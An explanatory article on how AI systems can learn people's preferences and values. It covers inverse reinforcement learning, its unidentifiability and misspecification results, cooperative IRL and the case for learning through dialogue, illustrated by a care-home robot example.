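# Learning others' preferences and values through dialogue with the people affected

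## Preferences, values and two ways to learn them

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can find out what people want. It matters most for systems that act with some independence, because nobody can write down in advance what such a system should do in every situation. The system can infer people's wishes from what they do, or it can ask them. Much of this work is called value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values.

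Suppose a care home uses a robot to play music, bring drinks and invite residents to activities in its common room. Over a few weeks, the robot records that one resident leaves whenever the music plays. She may dislike the music, she may like it but dislike the crowd it draws, or she may phone her daughter at that time of day. The robot should turn the music off in the first case, play it for her somewhere quieter in the second, and move it to later in the day in the third. It cannot tell from its records which explanation is right, but it might find out by asking her.

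### Whose wishes count

Several people have a stake in what the robot does. The manager bought it, and a nurse uses it by setting its timetable. The resident did neither, but the robot's choices change her afternoons. That makes her an affected party, which means anyone whose interests a system's actions affect, whether or not they use, buy or train it. The residents who come down for the music and the daughter, who may never have seen the robot, are also affected parties. People disagree about how broadly the term should apply.

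The distinction matters in practice because a manufacturer hears mostly from its buyers. For example, a manager who wants a lively common room may mark every departure as a failure, and a robot that learned from those marks would learn to keep people from leaving. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 91% named no particular group of people whose values a system should follow.

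### Preference and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a particular person's evaluation that compares one thing with another. Because it is an evaluation, it concerns what is better, not what is the case. The resident's ranking of the telephone call above the music is therefore a preference, but her liking for music is not yet one because it involves no comparison.

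People use "preference" more loosely in everyday speech. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four meanings: what someone enjoys more, what someone judges to be better, whom a rule favours, and what someone picks. The resident may enjoy an hour of music more than a call about her daughter's tax return and still judge the call to be better overall. Hausman argues that economists mostly do, and should, use the word for this overall judgement, which takes in every consideration the person finds relevant. Such a judgement is harder to form than a comparison of enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

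A value is something a person considers important, and one value can give reasons for many preferences. If the resident values closeness to her family, she will rank the call above the music, a visit above an outing, and perhaps a room near the telephone above one with a view. If her daughter then changes jobs and can only talk at seven, the resident will no longer want to leave at four, though she values her family as much as before. A robot that had learned only her earlier preference would still leave her out of the afternoon's music.

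Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) give a workplace example of the same mistake in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. A teacher who values consistency has turned down requests for thesis extensions. While the teacher is away, a digital assistant turns down another request in the teacher's name, from a student with a family emergency, though the teacher would have put care for the student above the rule. The assistant knew the teacher's past decisions but also needed to know the reasons for them. Hegemann and colleagues also place goals between values and preferences. A goal in their sense is a concrete end that serves a value, such as being at the telephone by four, and an observer who has worked out the goal may still be unable to tell which value it serves.

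Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that different values can lead to the same behaviour. The same value can also support opposite verdicts. In their example, two people both appeal to the good of the community, but one defends a factory because it brings jobs and the other opposes it because it pollutes.

AI researchers have nonetheless tended to treat preferences and values as the same thing. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the usual assumption that preferences are values in concrete form, so a machine that fits people's preferences also fits their values. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the papers they read used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The first figure was likely to be high because they built their sample outwards from four well-known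 papers on training AI systems from human feedback, an approach that works with preferences from the start. The second is uncertain because when two of the reviewers judged whether a given paper defined value, they agreed only about three times in four.

### What people choose and what they say

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice altogether and so do without any reference to states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest version of such a definition. Write C(B) for whatever a person chooses from a set of options B. Then, for that person,

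X is at least as good as Y if and only if X is in C(B) for some set B that also contains Y.

The resident could have stayed in the common room, but she went to her own room. By choosing it, she reveals that she ranks it at least as high as the common room.

That is true but not much help, because the options on the robot's list are not the ones she had in mind. She may have been choosing between speaking to her daughter and missing her. Choices also depend on what else is on offer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest skips dessert when the only fruit left is one apple, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Someone who saw only a record of the two choices might think the guest had changed their mind about apples. Choices depend on beliefs too. If the daughter is travelling this week and forgot to mention it, the resident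 will still leave at four because she expects a call.

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. How much it adds depends on how one interprets the answer. Behaviourists hold that preferences are merely redescriptions of behaviour, while mentalists hold that they are real. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist view and compare preferences to unobservable things in physics, such as electrons. A behaviourist would treat "I was phoning my daughter" as one more piece of behaviour, like the walk to the door, whereas a mentalist can treat it as a report from the person best placed to know. Some psychologists hold that people construct many preferences while someone is eliciting them, so the setting and wording help shape the answer.

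People often act differently from what they say they want, and their actions are not always the better guide to their preferences. Li notes that a person's surroundings may constrain her, or that she may be trading one value against another. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US federal health insurance programmes, gives the country's nursing homes a script for interviewing residents about their daily lives. In one worked example from CMS's *Preferences for Customary Routine and Activities* (2011), a resident who used to stay up watching television now goes to bed by eight. An observer would infer that the resident prefers early nights, but the resident explains that staff start therapy so early in the morning that by eight o'clock it is too tiring to stay up. The interviewer marks choosing a bedtime as "important, but can't do or no choice".

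Under CMS's *RAI Version 3.0 Manual* (2024), staff use observation only when neither the resident nor a relative can answer enough of the questions. They watch the resident for a week, tick an activity if she seems content during it, and leave it blank if she resists or withdraws. Under that rule, staff would leave "listening to music" blank for the resident in the example, and probably "doing things with groups of people" as well. The list also includes "use of phone in private", which staff could observe only by following her out of the room.

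### Policies and reward functions

Engineers need to represent what they learn about a person in a form that a machine can compute with. One such form is a policy, a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. "Leaves when music plays" is part of the resident's policy. The three explanations of her behaviour imply three different policies, but all three predict the same behaviour in every situation the robot has recorded, because the home has only ever played music at four o'clock and to a full room.

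| Situation | She dislikes the music | She dislikes the crowd | She telephones at four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music at four, full room | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Music at five, almost nobody there | leaves | stays | stays |
| No music at five, full room | stays | leaves | stays |
| No music at four, almost nobody there | stays | stays | leaves |

A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. Suppose the telephone explanation is right and the call is worth 10 to the resident, an hour of music 3 and an hour alone in her room 1. If music is at four, leaving for the call scores 10 and staying scores 3, so she leaves. If music is at five, staying scores 3 and leaving scores 1, so she stays. Her past behaviour includes no music at five, so a policy copied from it would not cover that case, but the reward function does. The robot can also use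 the reward function to compare timetables, since music at five gives her 13 over the two hours and music at four gives her 11.

With a person's wishes in this form, a machine can work out what to do in situations nobody has shown it and weigh a little of one good against a lot of another. The common training methods also need a number to increase. According to Smart and colleagues, researchers currently turn people's preferences into a reward function and then adjust the AI system until its output scores as high as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning also represents a person's preferences as a reward function, which the machine infers from her observed behaviour.

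A reward function scores outcomes with numbers, so if A scores more than B, and B more than C, then A must score more than C. People's preferences do not always follow this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, who prefers the first to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. No set of scores can represent these preferences. Many economists would dismiss them as irrational, but it is harder to call a person irrational for being unable to rank two losses, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A reward function would still rank those losses, even though the person cannot.

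### Dialogue, surveys, votes and ratings

There are many ways to ask people about their preferences and values. In a survey, they answer questions worded in advance. In a vote, they choose among options someone else drew up. In a rating, they score or compare items, as when people helping to train a chatbot read two replies and mark the better one. In a dialogue, later questions depend on earlier answers, and the person being asked can question, correct and give reasons.

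If the robot asks the resident to rate the music from one to five, she may well give it a four, which makes her leaving harder to explain. If it instead asks whether she would like the music quieter and lets her answer freely, she can reject the question and explain that the volume is fine, but it is four o'clock and her daughter is waiting. The robot's designers had not thought of the telephone, so no list of questions about music would have included it. In a dialogue, people must be able to point out that a question is about the wrong thing, and an online form can adapt its questions to earlier answers without allowing this. A comment box collects their reasons, but usually nobody follows them up.

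The nursing-home interview falls somewhere in between. It has sixteen fixed items and five permitted answers, but CMS also tells interviewers to repeat a long or indirect reply back to the resident, and encourages them to explore the reasons. In one worked example, a resident calls music unimportant because the home has only a television. The interviewer repeats this and asks whether music is unimportant or just unavailable. The resident would enjoy some jazz if there were a radio, and the recorded answer changes. In another example, a resident who worries about inhaling animal hair says, "It's very important for me NOT to be around animals". The correct code for this is "not important at all", so the record doesn't distinguish the resident's strong wish from indifference.

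CMS presents the interview as a first step in a continuing dialogue between residents and the people who care for them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of machines in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, so it is not a quantity that can be measured once and installed.

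### What the choice turns on

Theorems, philosophical arguments, working systems and experiments all bear on the choice between watching people and asking them. They help determine what behaviour can show, what asking adds and what asking distorts.

Behaviour can show a good deal, even in the care home. The robot could test each of the unobserved rows in the table, and a few afternoons of rearranged music would separate the three explanations. But the robot would be experimenting on the resident without telling her, and the table can include a factor such as the telephone only if someone has thought of it. It is also unclear how much would remain unresolved if the robot could watch her in every possible situation.

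Asking a person about her preferences might only save time, if one question yields what a month of trials would have. Or it might reveal things that watching her cannot, such as her reasons or which of her habits she considers mistakes. Anyone who holds that machines must learn values through dialogue needs the second, stronger claim, though the first is enough for an engineer who only wants the right timetable.

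Dialogue can also distort what the resident reports. She may call the music lovely because the nurse who chose it is standing beside her, which is why CMS has interviewers find a private place to talk. A question can also suggest an idea to her, and a persuasive questioner could give her a preference she did not have before. Answering takes effort too, and some people are less able to make that effort than others. Li warns that when communities have to work out and communicate their own values, the result depends on the institutions they have for doing so, and existing inequalities may widen. In the care home, a robot that learned only by talking would learn least about the residents who can no longer speak.

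## Inverse reinforcement learning and what behaviour leaves undecided

Suppose the care-home robot ran its experiments for a year and recorded what the resident did in every situation its designers could arrange. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard way to turn such a record into a reward function, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely how much it can recover. Enough observation removes much of the uncertainty. Some remains because people sometimes act against their own wishes, and nothing in the record shows which actions were mistakes.

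### From a policy to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for the policy that earns the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of finding the reward function from a given policy.

The algorithm starts with a description of the environment: the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The description also includes a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step she has to wait for it. The algorithm then takes the person's policy and assumes it is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn her more reward in the long run.

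That assumption does most of the work. In each state, the algorithm compares what she does with each thing she could have done instead. If her policy is optimal, her own action must lead to at least as much long-run reward as the alternative, so every comparison gives an inequality that the unknown rewards have to satisfy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem in matrix form. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

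(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when she follows her policy and when she takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she will collect from each state onwards. The left-hand side is therefore how much more she gains in the long run by following her policy now than by taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

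If the resident's only decision is whether to leave the music at four, the theorem requires only that leaving be worth at least as much as staying. The earlier figures of 10 for the telephone call and 3 for the music satisfy this condition, but so do 10 and 9, 1 and 0, and even 0 and 0. Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward function that makes the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The usual version adds a penalty for large rewards, which keeps most rewards at zero. This rule is convenient because a computer can solve the resulting problem quickly, but it doesn't make the chosen reward function more likely to be the resident's.

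### Allowing for random mistakes

If the resident once stays for the music at four, a strict assumption of optimality forces the algorithm to conclude that she values the two options equally. Many researchers therefore assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. The most common version is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

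P(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action b available to her. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes a now and chooses perfectly afterwards. The parameter β sets how closely her choices follow these values. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, her choices get closer to perfect.

Suppose that only the next hour matters, so Q is 10 for the call and 3 for the music. With β at 0.1 she leaves on about 67% of afternoons, and with β at 0.5 on about 97%. The observer can also work backwards from how often she leaves. The log odds of leaving equal β times the difference in value, so if she leaves 97% of the time, this product is about 3.5. Under the Boltzmann model, her behaviour therefore gives some information about how strongly she prefers one option, as well as which one she prefers.

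The model fits several sets of human data better than strict optimality, but it handles systematic mistakes poorly. Suppose the daughter works late on Thursdays and calls at five, and the resident keeps forgetting this. Every Thursday the resident leaves the music at four, waits by the telephone, and goes back downstairs before it rings. After enough Thursdays, an algorithm that treats every mistake as random will infer that she does not want the Thursday call.

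### Ambiguity that observation can remove

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why many reward functions fit one policy. One is that the units of reward are arbitrary. If every reward doubles, or rises by the same amount, the best policy stays the same. In their example, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), a change they compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. This is harmless while the robot serves one resident, but it matters once the robot has to weigh her wishes against a neighbour's, because neither person's behaviour determines how many of her units equal one of the neighbour's.

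The more serious reason is that the observer has seen too few situations. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations fit its behaviour in the first maze, but moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

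An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to estimate an agent's rewards. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst. Each choice halves the range in which that state's reward can lie, and the experimenter adjusts the odds for the next one. One environment can hold a whole round of these comparisons, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

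Amin and Singh call that degree of control unrealistic, and give a second method for an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. It picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions. They tested it on simulated ten-by-ten mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used only one maze still got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

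The care-home robot could likewise complete the earlier table of explanations by rearranging the afternoons. But every step of Amin and Singh's argument requires the resident to do what is best for her in each new arrangement.

### When the observer does not know how rational a person is

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that requirement. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever process turns R into her policy π, so p(R) = π, and it includes all her rationality, forgetfulness and bias.

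They also favour the observer by assuming that it knows the environment perfectly and already has the person's complete policy π. It can therefore predict everything she will do, and watching her further would add nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, and any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with her behaviour.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's second half, that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function, is true by definition. The first half means that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Whether the resident loves the music or hates it, and whether she longs for her daughter's calls or dreads them, there is some planner under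 which she leaves at four.

A robot that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret. If the robot follows a policy ρ from a starting state s, its regret under a reward function R is

Reg(ρ, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^ρ_R(s),

the most reward that any policy could earn minus what ρ earns. They then apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, which holds for every ρ:

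max_R Reg(ρ, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{ρ′, R} Reg(ρ′, R)(s).

Whatever the robot does, the resident might have a reward function under which the robot's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

The bound holds because if a reward function R is a candidate, so is its negative, −R. Let R be the candidate with the largest possible regret, and let M be the gap between its best and worst policies. The robot's policy is either at least M/2 below the best, which satisfies the bound, or at least M/2 above the worst. In the second case, the worst policy under R is the best under −R, so the robot falls at least M/2 short of the best under −R. For example, leaving may be worth 1 to the resident and staying −1, or the other way round. A robot that keeps her in the room risks a loss of 2, and so does one that sends her out. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in both cases.

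### Why simple explanations do not help

The planner in the proof is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest available. A preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, therefore doesn't rule them out, although it usually lets machine learning avoid results of this kind. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

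Suppose the robot has filled in the whole table and knows that the resident always leaves at four and always stays at five. Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs then look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving at four or staying at five, 0 for anything else | help her do whatever she does already |
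| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving at four or staying at five, 0 for anything else | keep her in the room at four and out of it at five |
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | anything, since nothing matters |

All three make the same predictions as the telephone explanation in every row of the table. The greedy pair looks the most sensible, but it would be of little use to a robot. By the earlier figures, the resident is better off with music at five than at four, but the greedy pair's reward function gives her one point an hour with either timetable. The robot therefore has no reason to move the music.

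The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the resident's policy, because a short program can recover the policy from the pair by running the planner on the reward function. Second, each degenerate pair is hardly more complex than the policy, because a few more instructions can turn the policy into the pair. For the greedy reward function, the instruction is to give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

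By the same reasoning, any sensible explanation has an opposite that implies the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. For the resident, the opposite explanation is that the call is worth −10 to her, the music −3 and an hour alone −1, and that she reliably chooses whatever is worst for her. This explanation is only a few symbols longer than the true one.

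Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to contain precise figures for every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study of a well-known betting puzzle in which participants disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't contain any of these judgements, so including them makes the program longer.

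This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program, and Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Translating between two languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as changing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function lengthen a program by at most a small constant "that we feel is intuitively low enough". For these languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, and that the opposite of any explanation is about as simple as the explanation itself. They conjecture, but do not prove,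 that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

Even if the conjecture is false, the true pair only ties with the degenerate ones, so simplicity still does not pick it out. The opposite pair is especially hard to rule out, because in any language where changing a sign adds little complexity, a person's reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

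An engineer might dismiss anti-greedy residents as implausible, adopt the Boltzmann model as roughly right, and expect the inferred rewards to be roughly right too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's policy may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that some departure is inevitable, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

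*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much small errors in its assumptions affect the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. A wrong value of β is harmless, since it only rescales the rewards. But even a tiny mistake in the discount rate, or about how actions change the environment, can produce an error of 0.5 or more, which means the inferred rewards are almost unrelated to the true ones.

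For example, suppose a reward function gives the resident 900 for entering the common room and subtracts 1,000 one hour later. If she discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 an hour, the later penalty counts as 900 when she enters, so the two amounts cancel. She acts the same with or without them, and no observer can tell whether they belong in her reward function. If the robot takes her discount factor to be 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and the visit appears to lower her total reward by 10, as much as the telephone call is worth. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the factor would have the same effect.

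Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects on the inferred reward, under the Boltzmann model and any other in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Someone who leaves on 51% of afternoons slightly prefers to leave, while someone who leaves on 49% slightly prefers to stay, so almost identical behaviour can reflect opposite preferences. Mistaking one preference for the other would do the resident little harm, because she hardly minds either way, but the distance measure does not reflect this.

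These worst-case results show that some reward functions lead to large errors, not that most do, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out certain reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problems. In experiments that Skalse and Abate describe, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of choice can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that better models reduce them. The errors matter less if the aim is only to copy a skill, because a machine can imitate an expert driver well without learning what the driver wants.

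### People whose wishes change with time

The usual models assume exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γ^t. Psychological experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how fast the value falls. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

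What she does next depends on how she deals with her change of mind. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it expecting to exercise, but goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it. The reward function is the same in all three cases. An observer who sees a member go home has to decide whether she still wants to exercise and is failing to, or no longer wants to.

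Skalse and Abate build a noisy, Boltzmann-like version of each type and prove that, in nearly every environment, behaviour leaves the reward function too uncertain. Even if the observer knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data, some reward functions will fit all her behaviour but imply different answers about what would be best for her if she weighed the next step differently. This is a problem for a machine meant to help people follow their longer-term wishes, because that requires knowing what they would choose if immediate rewards did not sway them.

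### Building in assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, a nurse who sees the resident hurry to the telephone every day assumes that the resident wants to talk.

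One reply to the theorem is therefore to build such assumptions into the robot. Someone then has to decide which ones, and if cultures differ in what they count as a mistake, an assumption that suits one resident may lead the robot to misjudge another. People disagree about whether the robot could avoid this problem by asking the resident, since her answer is also behaviour.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that tries to learn how much weight someone gives to different values. The method's designers start with a list of values for the situation. Experts then compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves a given value than the other, which teaches the system what the value means in practice. Finally, the system uses inverse reinforcement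 learning to infer from an agent's behaviour how much weight that agent gives to each value.

The comparisons provide information that behaviour would not. If an agent always chooses a over b and c, nobody can tell from its choices how it ranks b against c. Choices can also mislead about values. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a quick city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so takes the motorway. Someone who saw only that choice might think the driver cared more about sustainability.

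They tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving as many people as possible at any risk to themselves. The system learned what the two values meant from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered the weights on those values almost exactly, for example 0.201 and 0.800 where the true weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Given random pairs of action sequences, it predicted the agents' preferences correctly more than 99% of the time.

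The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai, with drivers who cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system reproduced their routes and predicted at least 95% of their preferences, but it got some of the weights wrong:

| One simulated driver | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

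On these roads, fuel consumption and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights on sustainability and efficiency lead to the same routes. A city that relied on the learned weights would wrongly conclude that this driver cares about sustainability. It would discover the mistake only if a road opened that saved fuel but took longer.

The method assumes that people all understand each value in much the same way, combine values by adding them up with fixed weights, and choose rationally on that basis, with other motives only breaking ties. The researchers programmed the simulated agents to meet these conditions and gave the system the agents' full policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. The results show that the algorithms work when the assumptions hold, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would do on real data.

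### Learning how a person makes mistakes

Some researchers, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, have tried to infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. This requires a list of possible biases, and any mistake not on the list will look like a preference.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner, without a fixed list. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways to make this possible: start from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjust it to fit the person, or train the planner on examples where the reward is already known. For instance, a robot might play cards with the resident, where it can assume that she wants to win, and learn what mistakes she tends to make. It could then use what it learned to interpret how she spends her afternoons.

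Both routes bring back a normative assumption. Starting near rationality means assuming that people mostly do what is good for them. Using the card games means assuming that the resident is trying to win, rather than letting someone else win out of kindness, and that she makes the same kinds of mistake about telephone calls as about cards. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found the approach difficult in practice.

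### A person who teaches

All of this work assumes that the person being observed is just going about her business. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who knows a machine is trying to learn from her can teach it better than she would by just doing the task. Making a cup of coffee efficiently, for example, is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a certain button is for. Ordinary IRL doesn't model these explanations and questions, because it assumes that the person is only trying to get the coffee made.

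Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each function it might be, and the two then act while watching each other. Both gain if the robot understands what the human wants, so she has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to learn.

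Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot does not know it. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that initially considered every θ equally likely will then expect θ to be about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as though the robot were not there is not the best way to teach it.

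Similarly, if the resident knew that the robot was trying to explain her departures, she could deliberately leave at four on a day without music. She would lose nothing by doing so, and it would rule out two of the three explanations.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games, which also makes it possible to relax the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the human's best strategy still involved teaching, and the robot served her better when it interpreted her actions as lessons.

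Cooperative IRL still needs a model of how a person's wishes lead to her actions, which now includes how she teaches. A robot that mistakes an ordinary action for a lesson may learn the wrong thing. In the best case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the person and the robot agree perfectly in advance on how each will act. Cooperative IRL also assumes that she knows her own reward function and that it stays fixed throughout the game. A resident who had not yet decided whether she would rather talk to her daughter or hear the music would have nothing definite to teach.

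The game also has only one human player, so other people affected, such as the resident's daughter, have no way to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version for groups with competing objectives as a possible extension.

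## The argument that machines need language to learn values

A person who teaches a robot by example has to choose her actions so that it learns the right lesson. The care-home resident could avoid this work by telling the robot that her daughter calls at four. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further, arguing that a machine cannot learn people's values well enough to act on them unless people can talk to it.

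### What ethical judgements depend on

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that people judge an action not only by what an onlooker can see, but also by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that applied, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose someone opens a fire hydrant. She may be putting out a fire or cooling children in a heatwave, and in a drought she may be breaking an emergency limit on water use. A neighbour who sees only the open hydrant doesn't know whether to help her or complain.

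Different behaviour can also follow the same norm. In another of their examples, one person responds to someone in pain by calling a nurse, while another rushes over to hold their hand. An algorithm that compares only the two actions will wrongly infer that the two people follow different norms.

Counterfactuals are in principle the easiest of these for an observer to learn, because a complete policy specifies what a person would do in every situation. But the policy does not specify the person's reasons. Arnold and colleagues add that a machine must be able to give reasons as well as learn them. If someone asks a robot why it is standing in a queue, it might need to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A robot that has only copied the behaviour of people in queues cannot give either explanation, and it is hard to correct by talking to it.

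### Learning from a shoplifter

Arnold and colleagues use a simple shop to show what can go wrong when a machine learns from behaviour. A shopper with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper. The penalty for getting caught stealing is 100, and in their list of rewards a thief who gets caught still receives the trinket's value. If p is the chance that the shop catches a thief, the shopper can expect the following rewards:

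| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 |
| Buy the trinket | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Steal the trinket | 60 − 100p |

Stealing is better than buying when 60 − 100p is more than 30, that is, when p is below 0.3. The example also has a small penalty for each moment spent in the shop, but this barely changes the result. If the shop took the trinket back from anyone it caught, the threshold would fall to about 0.19.

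A machine that watches this shopper, correctly infers the reward function and adopts it as its own will also steal. The shopper's reward function does not include the shopkeeper's loss. Watching the shopkeeper as well would reveal that loss, but the machine would still need a way to decide whose wishes should prevail.

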